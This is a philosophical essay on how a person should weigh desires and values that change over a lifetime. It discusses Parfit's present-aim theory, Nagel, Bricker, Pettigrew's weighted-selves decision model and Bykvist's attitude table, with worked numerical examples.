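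The rescuer, however, need not have changed his mind. His case shows that people can rationally care about things other than their own good, but Parfit also needs arguments about time to show how they should treat desires they had last year or will have in twenty years.

### "I" and "now"

A defender of self-interest can give up the claim that self-concern is more rational than every other concern and argue instead that the force of a reason extends over time. On this view, if a woman will have a reason next year to fulfil a desire she will have then, she already has that reason now. Parfit calls his reply the appeal to full relativity.

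The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick came close to the same argument. He noticed that if utilitarians must explain why anyone should give up his own happiness for the greater happiness of another, egoists should have to explain why anyone should give up a present pleasure for a greater one later. Parfit suggests that Sidgwick's hedonism kept him from seeing how serious this challenge was. Sidgwick may have thought it came from the absurd view that only present pleasure matters. It is much harder to answer someone who asks why he should aim at his own greatest happiness when he now wants or values something else more.

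The argument starts from the self-interested person's reply to the moralist. When the moralist asks why he ignores other people's desires, he answers that they are not his. He is asking what he should do, rather than what would be best from no particular point of view. So he must think that reasons can be agent-relative, meaning that something can be a reason for one person without being a reason for everyone.

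A person always decides what to do at a particular time, so the question he faces is "What shall I do now?" "I" refers to one person among many, and "now" refers to one time among many in the same way. If he can dismiss a desire because it isn't his, it seems that he can also dismiss a desire because it isn't his now, but the self-interest theory allows only the first.

| Theory | May I favour myself? | May I favour my present aims? |
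|---|---|---|
| Impartial morality | No | No |
| Self-interest theory | Yes | No |
| Present-aim theory | Yes | Yes |

This makes the self-interest theory a hybrid, and its opponents can attack it from both sides. If its defender says that favouring one time just because it is the present is arbitrary, the moralist can reply that favouring one person just because that person is oneself is equally arbitrary. If he says that he is entitled to his own point of view, the present-aim theorist can reply that his point of view is always the one he has at a particular time.

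Parfit says "here" doesn't need the same treatment because people cannot be in two places at once, so once we know who is acting and when, we also know where. He also thinks ordinary morality passes the test, although it gives people special duties to those close to them. A doctor has special duties to her present patients and none to those who have moved to another doctor. A father's duties to his children don't have to mention the present, because his children cannot stop being his children.

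The blog post *Incompletely Relative Rationality* (2005) shows how surprising the argument is. It quotes the philosopher John McDowell, who doubts that we can make sense of an otherwise rational person who cannot see how facts about his own future could give him reasons. Most people share this doubt, yet can easily imagine a rational person who cares nothing for others. If "I" and "now" are alike, people who hold both views need to explain the difference.

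Parfit makes a modest claim and a bold one about the likeness between "I" and "now". The modest claim is that if reasons can be relative to a person, they can be relative to a person at a time. This is enough to undermine the idea that every reason extends over a whole life. The bold claim is that if reasons are relative at all, they must be relative to both a person and a time, which would rule out the self-interest theory. He admits that the likeness is only formal, since times don't resemble people. It is a good reason to demand an explanation for treating them differently, but it can't show that no explanation exists.

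*Rationality and Time* describes a man named Proximus, who cares more about the near future just because it is near. He puts off pains even when he knows that delay will make them worse. The obvious objection is that a pain is no less painful for coming later. Parfit calls this an excellent argument against Proximus, but also "a two-edged sword". The self-interested person can't use it, because a pain is no less painful for being someone else's either.

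A self-interested person might say it is obvious that it matters who feels a pain but not when. Parfit responds with the case of a patient who wakes in hospital unable to remember the last few hours. Either he had ten hours of surgery without an anaesthetic yesterday, or he will have one hour of it later today. Most people in his place would hope they had already had the ten hours, because the pain would be over. In *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future*, Scheffler (2021) thinks Sidgwick was almost certainly mistaken to treat equal concern for all parts of one's conscious life as central to the common notion of rationality, since most of us have robust preferences that are inconsistent with it. A common preference may still be irrational, and Parfit concedes that evolution might explain this one. But if the self-interested person's only argument is that timing obviously doesn't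 matter, it is significant that most people don't find this obvious.

### If past desires can be ignored

A person who accepts both the self-interest theory and the desire theory of wellbeing has a further problem. If timing is irrelevant, he must give weight to desires he no longer has, as in the cases of Venice and the poet.

The self-interested person can reply that past desires give no reasons. But he can then no longer say that timing is irrelevant, so he has to explain why he should give full weight to a desire that he will have in ten years and doesn't have now. If he may ignore past desires because he doesn't have them now, he may ignore future desires for the same reason.

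This is a good objection to anyone who relies on temporal neutrality, but it doesn't show that future desires give no reasons. Future desires may differ from past ones in some other way, though Parfit says only that the difference may be hard to find. One candidate seems to be the requirement that a desire and its object coincide in time, which excludes the poet's old wish but lets someone plan for the house by the sea that he will want at seventy. But this requirement has trouble with regret, and it also admits future desires that the person now despises.

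### The young man who will become respectable

Parfit's most telling case comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A young man values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions, but believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. Nagel thinks the man could respond decisively in either of two ways. He might be so convinced that his future values are worthless that he refuses to consider them. Or he might treat all his values, present and future, as preferences, and accept the principle that one should live in whatever style one chooses. In that case he should take some care to keep a respectable middle age open.

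On the self-interest theory, he has to treat his values as preferences. He must not sign a petition or support a political movement if this might seriously embarrass his more conservative older self, unless an impartial calculation permits it. Suppose signing matters to him now with a strength of 6, his older self would mind with a strength of 10, and he is 70 per cent sure he will change. Leaving duration aside, the expected loss is 7, which outweighs the 6, so he should not sign. He may take into account the chance that he won't change, but not his contempt for the person he would become.

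Parfit thinks it is clearly irrational, and perhaps even logically impossible, to give equal weight to what one believes is justified and what one believes is worthless. He compares values with beliefs. Nobody can honestly say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". But a person can say that the earth is warming, that he used to deny it, and that he may deny it again when he is old. He regards his present belief as his view of how things are, and doesn't think he should average it with the beliefs he holds at other times. If values can be better or worse justified, the same is true of the young man's present values.

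Nagel would describe the young man's reasons as timeless, because the young man thinks his values are valid at every age. Parfit accepts this description but adds that someone trying to act on timelessly valid values can do no better than act on those he now believes to be valid.

Whether this argument applies depends on what the young man thinks about his own values. He may regard his love of risk as a matter of temperament, like a taste for cold showers, which some people love and others hate without either group being mistaken. In that case, he has no ground for contempt and would be sensible to keep his options open. Parfit therefore uses the argument to support the present-aim theory only where desires rest on value judgements, ideals or moral beliefs.

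The young man can think status worthless and still care whether he is miserable at forty-five. The critical version can require him to care about this, so he may have a good reason to start a pension. The pension would serve his present concern for his own future, even if he doesn't admire what he will spend it on.

### Growing wiser and growing worse

Someone might object that if the young man expects experience to make him wiser, he should give his future values more weight than his present ones. This seems to contradict the present-aim theory, but Parfit denies that it does. If a student can predict that she will come to think meat-eating wrong, and she believes that this later view will be better justified, she has in effect already changed her mind.

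The reply works when someone can foresee a particular change, but many people expect to grow wiser without knowing what they will come to think. A man of twenty may be fairly sure that some of his ideals are mistaken but not know which. He can't adopt his later views in advance, but he can avoid steps that would be hard to reverse. The present-aim theory gives him a reason to do so if he now wants to live by values that are really justified.

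People can also grow worse. Suppose a lawyer thinks that her standards were right when she was young and that she has since become lazy and too fond of money. On Parfit's view, she should give more weight to what she used to value. But again, this is because she now believes those standards were right, even if she cares less about them. If she had come to think they were priggish, she would have no such reason to go back to them.

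Since values don't generally improve or decline over time, giving equal weight to all one's values, past, present and future, may seem a fair compromise. A sceptic can add that it is arrogant to suppose one is more likely to be right now than at other times. Parfit sees some force in this but denies that it helps the self-interest theory. If the young man should doubt his ideals because he will disagree with them in twenty years, he should also doubt them because equally thoughtful people disagree with them today. He would then have to give weight to those people's ideals too, since the argument gives no reason to count only his own.

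A defender of self-interest could reply that an older self, unlike a stranger, knows how this particular life turned out. That would justify listening to him with special care. But it is a reason to listen to whoever knows more, and on some questions a parent or an old friend may know more than he does.

### Regret and exploitation

Parfit argues that an act isn't necessarily irrational just because someone knows they will regret it. He imagines that he once borrowed a large sum to help people in great distress, knowing that he would have to work for years in a profession he detests to pay it back. Later he comes to know another group of people in distress. He doesn't think that they have a stronger claim, but he is now more vividly aware of their suffering and most wants to help them. He can't borrow again, so he regrets the loan. His regret doesn't show that it was irrational to help the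 first group. Regret is good evidence of a mistake when people have since learned something, but he has only come to care more about someone else.

Nagel objected that, under the instrumental theory, a person can have a reason to do now what he will later have a reason to undo, and even to lay traps for his future self. The young man might give away an inheritance so that his older self can't spend it on a large house.

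A dealer can also make money from someone whose preferences shift. Parfit describes a person who, in March, prefers a large reward in June to a smaller one in May, but who prefers the smaller one by the end of April, when it is close. If this person starts with the May reward, a dealer could charge him a fee in March to exchange it for the June reward and another fee at the end of April to change it back. He would have paid two fees to end up with the reward he started with.

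Parfit gives a milder example from his own life. At each moment he best achieves his present aims by wasting no energy on being tidy, but because he is never tidy, he achieves less at each later time.

He replies that this involves no contradiction. Two business rivals can each have a reason to undo what the other does, and so can one person at two different times. The self-interest theory leads to similar trouble between people. If everyone in a group does what is best for himself, each may end up worse off than if everyone had shown restraint. Defenders of the theory say that this is no objection, because their theory is about what individuals have reason to do. A present-aim theorist can likewise say that his is about what individuals have reason to do at particular times. Parfit grants that both objections have some force, but together they support an impartial morality rather than the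 self-interest theory.

This is a better reply to the defender of self-interest than to the man who has paid the dealer. But a clear-headed person usually has present desires about his own future, including a desire not to waste money. If he can see in March what will happen in April, he already has a reason to refuse the exchange or to bind himself to it. The dealer can exploit him only if he fails to see the change coming or doesn't care now about what he will lose.

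### Whether a later self is like another person

The most serious objection is that "I" and "now" differ in a way that matters. Every later time in a person's life will eventually be "now" for him, but nobody else will ever be "I" for him. Parfit says that the objection has some force.

Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, discusses a traditional argument that gives more weight to the difference between one's later self and other people. People who go to the dentist now to avoid toothache later are compensated for the discomfort by their own later good, whereas someone made to suffer for another person's benefit gets nothing in return. This is a reason to accept sacrifices within a life that one would reject between lives, and it shows that the self-interest theory isn't an arbitrary mixture.

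Hammerton (2016), in *Patient-Relativity in Morality*, argues that relativity to persons and relativity to times are logically independent. A moral rule could forbid killing one person to stop others from killing several, yet permit killing one now if this were the only way to stop oneself from killing several later. Hammerton also thinks it can matter who is affected. In one example, Alfred can keep either one promise tonight or five equally weighty promises tomorrow. If he made each promise to a different person, the person he lets down tonight has a complaint. If he made all six to his colleague Marvin, Marvin benefits overall, and breaking tonight's promise is much easier to justify. Hammerton presents this relativity to the person affected as a new objection to the appeal to full relativity. The example at least suggests why people treat trade-offs within a life differently from trade-offs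 between people, since within a life the same person both loses and gains.

Adams doubts that the self-interested person needs to explain why persons matter in a way that times do not. Parfit gives pain a rational importance that he would not give to the smell of eucalyptus, and he offers no argument for the difference because he finds it obvious. By Adams's reasoning, people who find the difference between persons and times just as obvious don't need an argument either.

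These replies seem to me to defeat the bold claim that reasons must be relative to times if they are relative to persons. They give the self-interest theory less support when values change. Someone who hates the dentist's drill still agrees that toothache is bad, and he will be glad to have avoided it. The young man's reward for giving up his causes would be status and tranquillity, which he thinks worthless. Whether they would compensate him depends on whether his future values can determine what is good for him, which is the point in dispute. Brink acknowledges this difficulty in an earlier paper, *Prudence and Authenticity*. When middle age and parenthood are likely to temper a young person's radicalism, temporal neutrality appears to require the person to subordinate or at least moderate current ideals for the sake of future ones, which may seem to sacrifice authenticity.

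Parfit can also agree that Proximus is irrational and that people should care equally about all parts of their future without accepting the self-interest theory, because the critical version can include this requirement. He only has to deny that concern for one's own good must always come first. To support that denial, he can use the case of the rescuer, which doesn't depend on any likeness between times and persons.

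### What a person has reason to do and what is good for him

None of this shows that satisfying present desires is best for people. In section 62 of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit says that when we judge what is in someone's interests, we should give equal weight to all parts of his life and no extra weight to his present desires. He thinks all plausible theories of self-interest agree on this. A person can therefore have most reason to do something that is worse for him, as the rescuer does.

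Parfit believes that people who overlook this gap end up with odd views about wellbeing. The painter J. M. W. Turner wanted his pictures to hang together in a separate gallery. It seems reasonable for him to have pursued this aim even if doing so made him somewhat less happy. Anyone who accepts the self-interest theory, which holds that it is rational to do only what is best for oneself, must then say that the gallery would have been good for Turner. It seems to follow that people who declined to build it a century after his death harmed him. If we give up the theory, we can say that Turner's aim was reasonable and that nobody harmed him.

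The gap matters to anyone who acts on another person's behalf. When Ruth refuses to jump on the morning of her fortieth birthday, the present-aim theory may imply that she has most reason to stay on the ground. But on the same theory, her friend's reasons depend on his own aims, whether he wants what is best for Ruth or to respect her choices.

We can't infer her friend's reasons from Ruth's unless we assume that a helper should promote whatever the other person has most reason to do, which is far from obvious. A mother might agree that her son has most reason to give all his money to a cause he believes in, and still refuse to hand over what she has put aside for his old age. Even if she accepted the principle, she would have to decide which of his aims, at which time, should guide the terms of a thirty-year trust. Parfit's theory ties her son's reasons to his aims at each moment he acts,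 and those aims may change several times before the trust ends.

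## Giving weight to every desire in a life

The mother who sets up a thirty-year trust could count all of her son's aims, whenever he has them, instead of choosing among them. One argument for doing so starts from the son's own reasons. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel argues that a reason a person will have later is already a reason for him now.

### Reasons without dates

Suppose a woman is moving to Rome next year and will then have a reason to speak Italian. It would be odd to tell her that she has no reason to take lessons until she arrives. Nagel explains this by arguing that reasons are timeless. If there is a reason for something to happen at some time, there is a reason at every earlier time to help bring it about. If only present desires gave reasons, someone with no present interest in Italian would have no reason to prepare for what she knows she will want. According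 to *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons* (MacIntosh, 2001), Nagel thinks that limiting reasons to present desires excuses the false belief that one's future self is less real than one's present self.

The Italian lessons are an easy case because nothing the woman wants now counts against them. The young man who wonders whether to sign a petition is in a harder position. He has a reason to sign, and in twenty years he will have a reason to wish he hadn't. If both reasons are timeless, he has both today, but that doesn't settle which is stronger. MacIntosh points out that Nagel does not know what the timeless reasons are. They might have to be reasons that everyone could share at all times, in which case a person's earlier and later reasons would never conflict. But that would amount to a universal morality, and the young man wanted to know how to weigh his own changing preferences.

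MacIntosh defends the view that reasons come from present desires by arguing that a rational person's values can't seriously conflict over time. On his account, people should keep their values as long as doing so makes them more likely to get what they value, and should give them up when that would serve those values better. He imagines a prisoner who cares only about shortening his sentence. If others will help the prisoner only once he comes to care about keeping agreements, his present aim gives him reason to change. His later values then conflict with his earlier ones only in ways that the earlier ones gave him reason to accept.

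MacIntosh's rule removes many conflicts, but only for people whose desires change in the way it allows. When Frank lost his taste for rock and came to like easy listening a week before his party, he became less likely to hear rock. If his old wish to hear it didn't depend on his still having that wish, the rule implies that he was irrational to change, which is a harsh judgment of a change in musical taste. Anyone who thinks that people can change their desires without making a mistake still needs a way to weigh the old desire against the new one.

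### The lifetime sum

The simplest way is to add up everything the person ever wants. The sum in the first section of strengths and fulfilments had no dates. With dates, it becomes:

V = Σₜ Σᵢ sᵢₜ × fᵢ

Here sᵢₜ is the strength of desire i in year t, and fᵢ is, as before, +1 if the desire is ever fulfilled and −1 if it never is. A desire that lasts ten years therefore counts ten times as much as an equally strong desire that lasts one.

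An example in *Prudence* (Bricker 1980) shows how much it matters whether a desire's duration counts. A man has devoted his life to producing a masterpiece that will make him famous after his death. He finishes it, then contracts a deadly disease. As his last act, he can send the manuscript to a publisher or leave it where nobody will find it. He now decides, calmly and seriously, that he doesn't care about posthumous fame and would rather not publish. Bricker gives no numbers, but suppose the man wanted fame with a strength of 5 for forty years and has wanted not to publish with a strength of 10 for one day. If only strength counts, he should not publish, by 10 to 5. Multiplying strength by duration in years reverses the result, favoring publication by 200 to about 0.03.

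Bricker claims only that prudence requires the man to take the old desire into account, not that he must satisfy it. He uses "prudence" to mean success in satisfying one's preferences over a whole life, and leaves open whether being prudent is rational. He also mentions a forward-looking kind of prudence that ignores past preferences. By that standard, the man would clearly be prudent not to publish.

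The old desire counts for Bricker because the man, if asked in his youth, would have refused to leave the decision to his altered later self. Bricker's theory automatically excludes desires that are conditional on their own persistence, because he has people rank entire possible worlds, including what they will want in them. Someone ordering dinner may want dessert but be too full to want it after the meal. If her desire was conditional on her still wanting it, she already ranks a world with unwanted dessert below one with no dessert, so her preferences before and after dinner do not conflict.

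### Particular desires and whole lives

Parfit thought that adding up particular desires was the wrong way to judge a life. In an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, he calls desire theories that do this "summative" and prefers "global" theories, which count only preferences about one's whole life or about a part of it taken as a whole.

Parfit illustrates the difference with an addictive drug. Someone offers you a first injection, after which you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another. Neither the desire nor the injections are pleasant or painful in themselves, but the desire becomes very painful if you don't fulfil it within an hour. You will always have plenty of the drug. Most people would refuse this offer. But if each craving has a strength of 8, forty years of addiction contain about 14,600 fulfilled cravings, which together seem to far outweigh the one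 frustrated wish not to be an addict. A global theory gives the answer Parfit wants because it counts only that wish, which you formed after taking the daily cravings into account.

The arithmetic depends on counting fulfilments rather than time. Suppose each craving lasts five minutes before you inject the drug, while you wish all day that you were not addicted. If time is measured in minutes, a craving of strength 8 contributes 40 units a day to the dated sum, and a wish of strength 1 contributes 1,440. The dated sum therefore implies that you should refuse, as Parfit thinks, even though it is a summative theory.

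Heathwood doubts that the case is a counterexample. He finds it hard to imagine wanting something strongly, knowing that one is getting it, still wanting it as it happens, and taking no pleasure in it. On Parfit's own account, an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it. The injections would then be pleasant, and the addiction would be much like craving a cup of coffee every morning and always getting one. Heathwood adds that the word "addiction" makes us assume that something bad is happening. He compares the person who wishes to be free of the drug to someone whose severe religious upbringing has left him with an aversion to innocent pleasures. Losing the aversion would be best, but if he can't, he may do better to enjoy the pleasures and put up with the aversion.

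This is a good reply if the wish is a relic of that kind, but it is less convincing if the person has thought about it and wants a life that doesn't revolve around a syringe. Heathwood assumes that this wish is weaker than the cravings, but as the sum in minutes shows, a weaker wish can still outweigh them if it lasts all day.

Parfit's other case compares fifty years of great happiness, love and achievement with an endless life that contains only a few small pleasures each day. If we add up particular desires, the endless life eventually has the higher total, but Parfit didn't believe it would be better for him. Heathwood answers with a series of lives. A life of a hundred years, each 95 per cent as good as a year of the first life, seems better than the fifty years. Two hundred years of slightly lower quality seem better still. If we keep doubling the length and lowering the quality a little,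 we reach the endless drab life. If each step is an improvement, that life must be better than the first. Heathwood accepts this conclusion. Someone who finds it incredible could reject one of the steps, though it is hard to say which.

He also observes that if the person in the drab life constantly wished for the shorter one, the summative theory might support Parfit's conclusion. That wish would be frustrated every day of an endless life, and the small pleasures might not outweigh the frustration.

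A global theory does not settle which times count when a person's preferences change. At thirty a woman may most want a life of travel, and at sixty she may most want to have stayed in one place and raised a family. Both preferences are about her whole life, and they conflict. She still has to choose between them or combine them.

### Total or average

Bricker combines a person's desires from every moment of her life into what he calls a timeless ranking of the lives open to her. At each moment, she gives each of these lives a number for how much she wants it, and the ranking comes from adding up each life's numbers over all the moments. The result may not match her ranking at any particular moment, and Bricker admits that the perspective is "abstract and artificial".

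Simply adding up a person's ratings of a life over time goes wrong when the lives being compared differ in length. Bricker considers a dying man who could have fifty years of life or fifty-one. The man would spend the extra year in mental and physical decline, and he has always thought such a year not worth having. At every moment in either life, he rates the shorter life 101 and the longer one 100. The longer life still gets the higher total, because it has an extra year of ratings to add.

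| | Fifty years | Fifty-one years |
|---|---|---|
| Number he gives it each year | 101 | 100 |
| Total | 5,050 | 5,100 |
| Average | 101 | 100 |

The longer life is better when judged by the total, even though he never preferred it. The extra year adds 100 points because he still approves of his earlier successes while he declines. Bricker therefore uses the average, which gives the right answer here.

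The average works only if each number already reflects how long the life is. Otherwise, dying at thirty after rating one's life at 91 every year would count as better than living to ninety and rating it at 90 every year. Bricker can reply that his numbers are for complete lives, so someone who wants to live long will give the short life a lower number.

Bricker gives every moment the same weight in his average. He also assumes that a score of 100 at one age means the same as a score of 100 at another. Pettigrew gives up equal weights and tries to justify comparing scores across ages.

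### Pettigrew's weighted average

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew came to the problem through his own decision about whether to adopt a child. He could not make up his mind for over a decade, partly because he expected that being a parent would change what he valued. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) treats a person as a group made up of their selves at different times. In a blog post with the same title (Open for Debate, 2021), he explains that the present self decides for the group until a later self takes over.

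The present self should choose the option with the highest value of:

V(a) = Σₛ P(s) Σᵢ αₛᵢ Uₛᵢ(a)

P(s) is the probability the present self gives to state s if she chooses option a. A state includes how the world turns out and how her values develop. Uₛᵢ(a) is how much her self at time i in state s values the outcome, and αₛᵢ is the weight she gives that self. The weights in each state add up to 1.

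The person deciding uses only her present beliefs, since they should already reflect whatever she can learn from her past and likely future opinions. Values are different, because a committee's members can't complain if the chair relies on her own best estimate of the facts, but they can if she considers only what she wants.

Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who has to choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She values self-direction, and police work would give her less of it. But people tend to adopt values that suit their jobs, so she expects to like police work once she is doing it. On a common scale, she now gives police work 3 and conservation work 5. If she joins the police, her later self will give police work 10. If she goes into conservation, her values won't change and her later self will still give it 5.

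If only her present and future selves count, and her present self has weight α, joining the police is worth 3α + 10(1 − α) and conservation is worth 5. She should then join the police if α is less than 5/7, or about 0.71. Police work is worth 6.5 when α is 0.5, but only 4.4 when α is 0.8. If her past self also counts and rated the jobs as she does now, and all three selves have equal weight, police work is worth 5.33, slightly more than conservation.

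Averaging the values that different selves give to outcomes can lead to a different choice from averaging their overall verdicts on the options. In one of Pettigrew's examples, two friends consider seeing a film called *Washington*, which is either a biopic of the president or a political drama. Maura gives the biopic a value of 3 and the drama −5, and is 75 per cent sure that the film is the biopic. Noni's values and confidence are the other way round. Each gives staying at home a value of 0 and going an expected value of 1, so both want to go. But if we average their values for each kind of film, both kinds get −1, so they should stay at home. They agree on going only because at least one of them is badly mistaken about which kind of film it is. Pettigrew therefore combines the selves' values for outcomes rather than their verdicts on options.

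This makes the answer depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. If we describe the outing only as "seeing *Washington*", the average is 1 and the friends should go. Pettigrew finds the same problem in a decision about whether to adopt a child whose character the parent will gradually discover. Adopting beats not adopting by 2 to 1 under a coarse description but loses by 0 to 1 under a finer one. He proposes describing outcomes in enough detail to include everything any of the person's selves will ever care about. That fixes the answer in principle, but someone deciding whether to adopt can hardly know what they will care about after ten years as a parent.

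### Comparing strengths across selves

Aneri's decision also depends on the 10 that her later self gives police work. If that number were 4, weighting her present and later selves equally would favour conservation by 5 to 3.5. So we need to know what it means for a later self to value something at 10 on an earlier self's scale.

The method of gambles that Brandt took from von Neumann and Morgenstern doesn't show how to compare the strength of desires held at different times. It places each outcome between a person's best and worst outcomes at one time, but the numbers assigned to those two are arbitrary. Averaging a person's earlier and later numbers without a common scale would be like averaging Celsius temperatures with Fahrenheit ones.

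Pettigrew considers several ways to compare the desires of different selves. The economist John Harsanyi suggested that we can imagine being in other people's positions, with their values, and rank those positions. Using this method, Aneri would compare being her present self in conservation with being her future self in the police. But the philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that people can't imagine their way into a self that a major experience has transformed, and Aneri most needs help with decisions that lead to such experiences.

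Another proposal gives everyone's worst outcome a value of 0 and their best outcome a value of 1. Pettigrew objects that a man could then raise the value of a lemon ice cream just by imagining more horrible tortures. His worst outcome would get worse, and everything between it and his best outcome would move up the scale.

It seems more promising to compare the two scales using things about which a person hasn't changed her mind, but this gives them at most a common unit, not a common zero. Suppose Aneri likes chocolate and vanilla ice cream exactly as much as she always did. A complete outcome includes her job as well as her dessert, and her change of values affects how much she values every complete outcome. So at most, the difference that chocolate makes to an outcome's value has stayed the same. A common unit would be enough if the same selves existed whatever she chose. But Aneri's choice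 determines which later self will exist, so moving the zero of the police officer's scale could reverse the result.

Pettigrew's solution is to compare the change in how much someone values one outcome with the difference between how much she used to value two others. Suppose Aneri can judge that the value she gives police work has risen by as much as the gap between her old values for two other outcomes. If that gap was 7 points, police work has gone from 3 to 10. Two such judgements, about different outcomes, fix both the unit and the zero of her new scale relative to her old one.

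People do make judgements like this, as when a father says he cares more about his daughter's school play than he used to care about his own career. But the later self is best placed to make them, and Aneri has to decide before she becomes that self. She can only predict how much more she will value police work, perhaps by asking officers who once felt as she does. More basically, the later self may be unable to remember how strongly she used to want things, since people who have lost a desire may underrate it. Bricker assumes that strengths at different times are comparable. Pettigrew shows which judgements would make them comparable, but not that people can make those judgements reliably.

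### What may set the weights

Pettigrew doesn't think that rationality fixes the weights. Instead, he offers considerations for people to reflect on, all based on Parfit's idea that we have more reason to care about selves closely connected to us. Two selves may be connected because they share memories and beliefs or value the same things. A past self may also have made sacrifices that benefit the present self.

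Pettigrew uses this last connection to argue against Brandt, who thought it strange to decide partly on the basis of what one wanted ten years ago. In Pettigrew's example, Blandine wanted for years to be a musician and gave up time with her friends to practise and study. She has suddenly lost this desire and now wants to study particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place to study physics, which she could not have won without her earlier work.

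Pettigrew compares Blandine with Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up much of her free time to educate her and hoped she would go to university. Most people would think it reasonable for Roshni to give some weight to that hope, and Pettigrew thinks it is also reasonable for Blandine to give some weight to what her past selves wanted. He then argues that someone who has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by her past selves is obliged to give their preferences some weight.

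An obvious difference between the two cases is that Roshni's grandmother never stopped valuing education, whereas Blandine abandoned music. Pettigrew replies that if we think of Blandine as a series of selves, the earlier ones never changed their minds either, because they still held their values when they ceased to exist. But their motives also differed. The grandmother made her sacrifices for Roshni's sake, while the young Blandine practised and studied because she wanted to be a musician. If a stranger's hard work happens to benefit us, we don't usually owe it to him to take up his profession.

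Pettigrew also replies to Brandt about the sceptic who asks for a priest on his deathbed. Brandt suggested that we could ignore the request because it isn't "ideal". But Brandt ignores past desires as well, so nothing the man ever wanted would count, and it wouldn't matter what anyone did. Pettigrew thinks the man may not have changed his values, but may be tempted to act against them, as people are when offered chocolates. By contrast, Pettigrew describes an atheist who is moved to a sincere conversion by Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is fatally injured on her way home. Few people would object if she asked for a priest.

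### Discounting and exploitation

If connections weaken with time, more distant future selves should get less weight. Decision theorists often say that anyone who discounts the future must do so exponentially, by the same proportion each year. If next year counts for 90 per cent as much as this year, the year after must count for 81 per cent. The relative weight of any two future years then stays the same as they approach, so a person with stable values won't come to prefer an earlier reward to a later one just because both are now closer. With other patterns she might, and Parfit's dealer could then exploit her.

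When values change, the weights can cause the same trouble. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Fernando, can sign up to give a tenth of his pension to charity after he retires. He now wants to sign up, but expects that he will later want the money to go to his children. In Pettigrew's example, the decision is irreversible. Suppose instead that Fernando can pay a fee to sign up and another to withdraw, and that he values the two uses of the money as follows.

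| | Charity | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Value to Fernando now | 10 | 4 |
| Value to Fernando when retired | 4 | 8 |
| Average now (present self 0.7, retired self 0.3) | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| Average when retired (earlier self 0.3, retired self 0.7) | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| Average with equal weights, at either time | 7 | 6 |

If he always gives the most weight to his current self, he will pay to sign up now and pay again to withdraw when he retires. If he gave both selves equal weight, he would sign up and never withdraw. He could also avoid the second fee by keeping his present weights after he retires, but he would then have to give his earlier self more than twice as much weight as his retired self.

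Pettigrew denies that being exploitable makes a person irrational. He also denies that rationality requires equal weights, because they could alienate people from their own decisions. A woman of thirty, for example, would have to treat what she cares about now as one opinion among fifty or sixty, most of them held by her future selves. Both points fit his picture of a person as a group. The first is close to Parfit's reply about the business rivals, though Fernando, unlike either rival, pays both fees himself.

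### Who decides the weights

Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that the theory gives people little practical help. Fernando can't decide what to do from the formula alone, since he can get either answer by changing the weights. In the published version of the case, his older self wants to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should choose charity and can support this by pointing out that Fernando is more closely connected to his present self.

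But Burri also imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will prefer charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, Fernanda should commit herself to the portraits. Burri thinks it is at least reasonable to say that Fernanda's later values are morally better and deserve more weight. The formula can accommodate this judgment too, because it is flexible enough to fit almost any judgment. Burri still recommends the book, since she doubts that any work in decision theory could offer much more guidance.

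In a review of Pettigrew's book, Strohmaier (2021) suggests that Pettigrew too quickly dismisses another possible source of weights, people's preferences about what to value. Giang, one of Pettigrew's examples, values seriousness and sees no point in joking with friends, but he would like to value frivolity a little more. He could reasonably give extra weight to a later self who values it more. Pettigrew objects to letting such preferences overrule all others, but that is no reason to deny them any influence on the weights.

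Giang's preference about what to value is itself a present preference, and he may lose it. The same difficulty arises for any weights the present self chooses. A person who gives her present self a weight of 1 and every other self 0 satisfies the formula, but she is following something very like the present-aim theory. In Open for Debate, Pettigrew answers that people have something like a moral duty to give some weight to the later selves their decisions affect, and perhaps to earlier selves who made sacrifices for them. This rules out the extreme case but still lets the present self choose from a wide range of weights.

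One way to try to be neutral is to average the weights that all the selves would choose, which treats their opinions about the weights as equally important. In the example with the fees, Fernando now gives his present self 0.7 and his retired self 0.3, and when he retires he will reverse those weights, so the average is 0.5 each. The younger Fernando may not agree that the two opinions are equally important. To decide how much each opinion should count, he needs a further set of weights, and the two selves can disagree about those too.

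Frank's wife has the same difficulty when she chooses the music. A month before the party, Frank might have told her to give his later tastes very little weight, but on the night he would tell her to ignore his earlier ones. If she lets him set the weights on the night, she has already given his present view more authority than his earlier one.

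## Bykvist on earlier and later selves who disagree

Bykvist compares one period of a life with another by asking only how much the person favours each period while living through it. He does not use Pettigrew's weights.

His main example comes from Nagel. Suppose Vera lives an adventurous life sailing the oceans in her twenties and a quiet one tending a garden in her seventies. At each age, she prefers the life she is living to the one she expects or remembers.

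We could say that youth is the better period relative to the time when Vera is young, and old age the better one relative to the time when she is old. But then we couldn't tell her whether her life has become better or worse, because the answer would depend on how old she was when she asked. Bykvist thinks this is a big drawback, so he looks for an answer that is the same at every age.

### The attitude table

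Bykvist puts a person's attitudes in a table. Each row is for a time when she has the attitudes, and each column is for the part of her life they are about. He fills it in like this for a case such as Vera's:

| | Towards her youth | Towards her old age |
|---|---|---|
| Vera when young | 4 | 1 |
| Vera when old | 1 | 2 |

A positive number means that she favours the period, a negative number that she disfavours it, and zero that she is neutral. Her synchronic attitudes are on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, and her diachronic attitudes are in the other two cells. (Bykvist has also used a table like this for possible lives instead of times.)

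Each number stands for Vera's overall attitude to everything that happens in her life during the period. Bykvist assumes that the periods are equally long, that her attitudes don't change within a period, and that none of them is conditional on its own persistence. He also assumes that she is equally rational, informed and independent at both ages, so we can't settle the matter by calling young Vera naive or old Vera forgetful.

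### The diagonal rule

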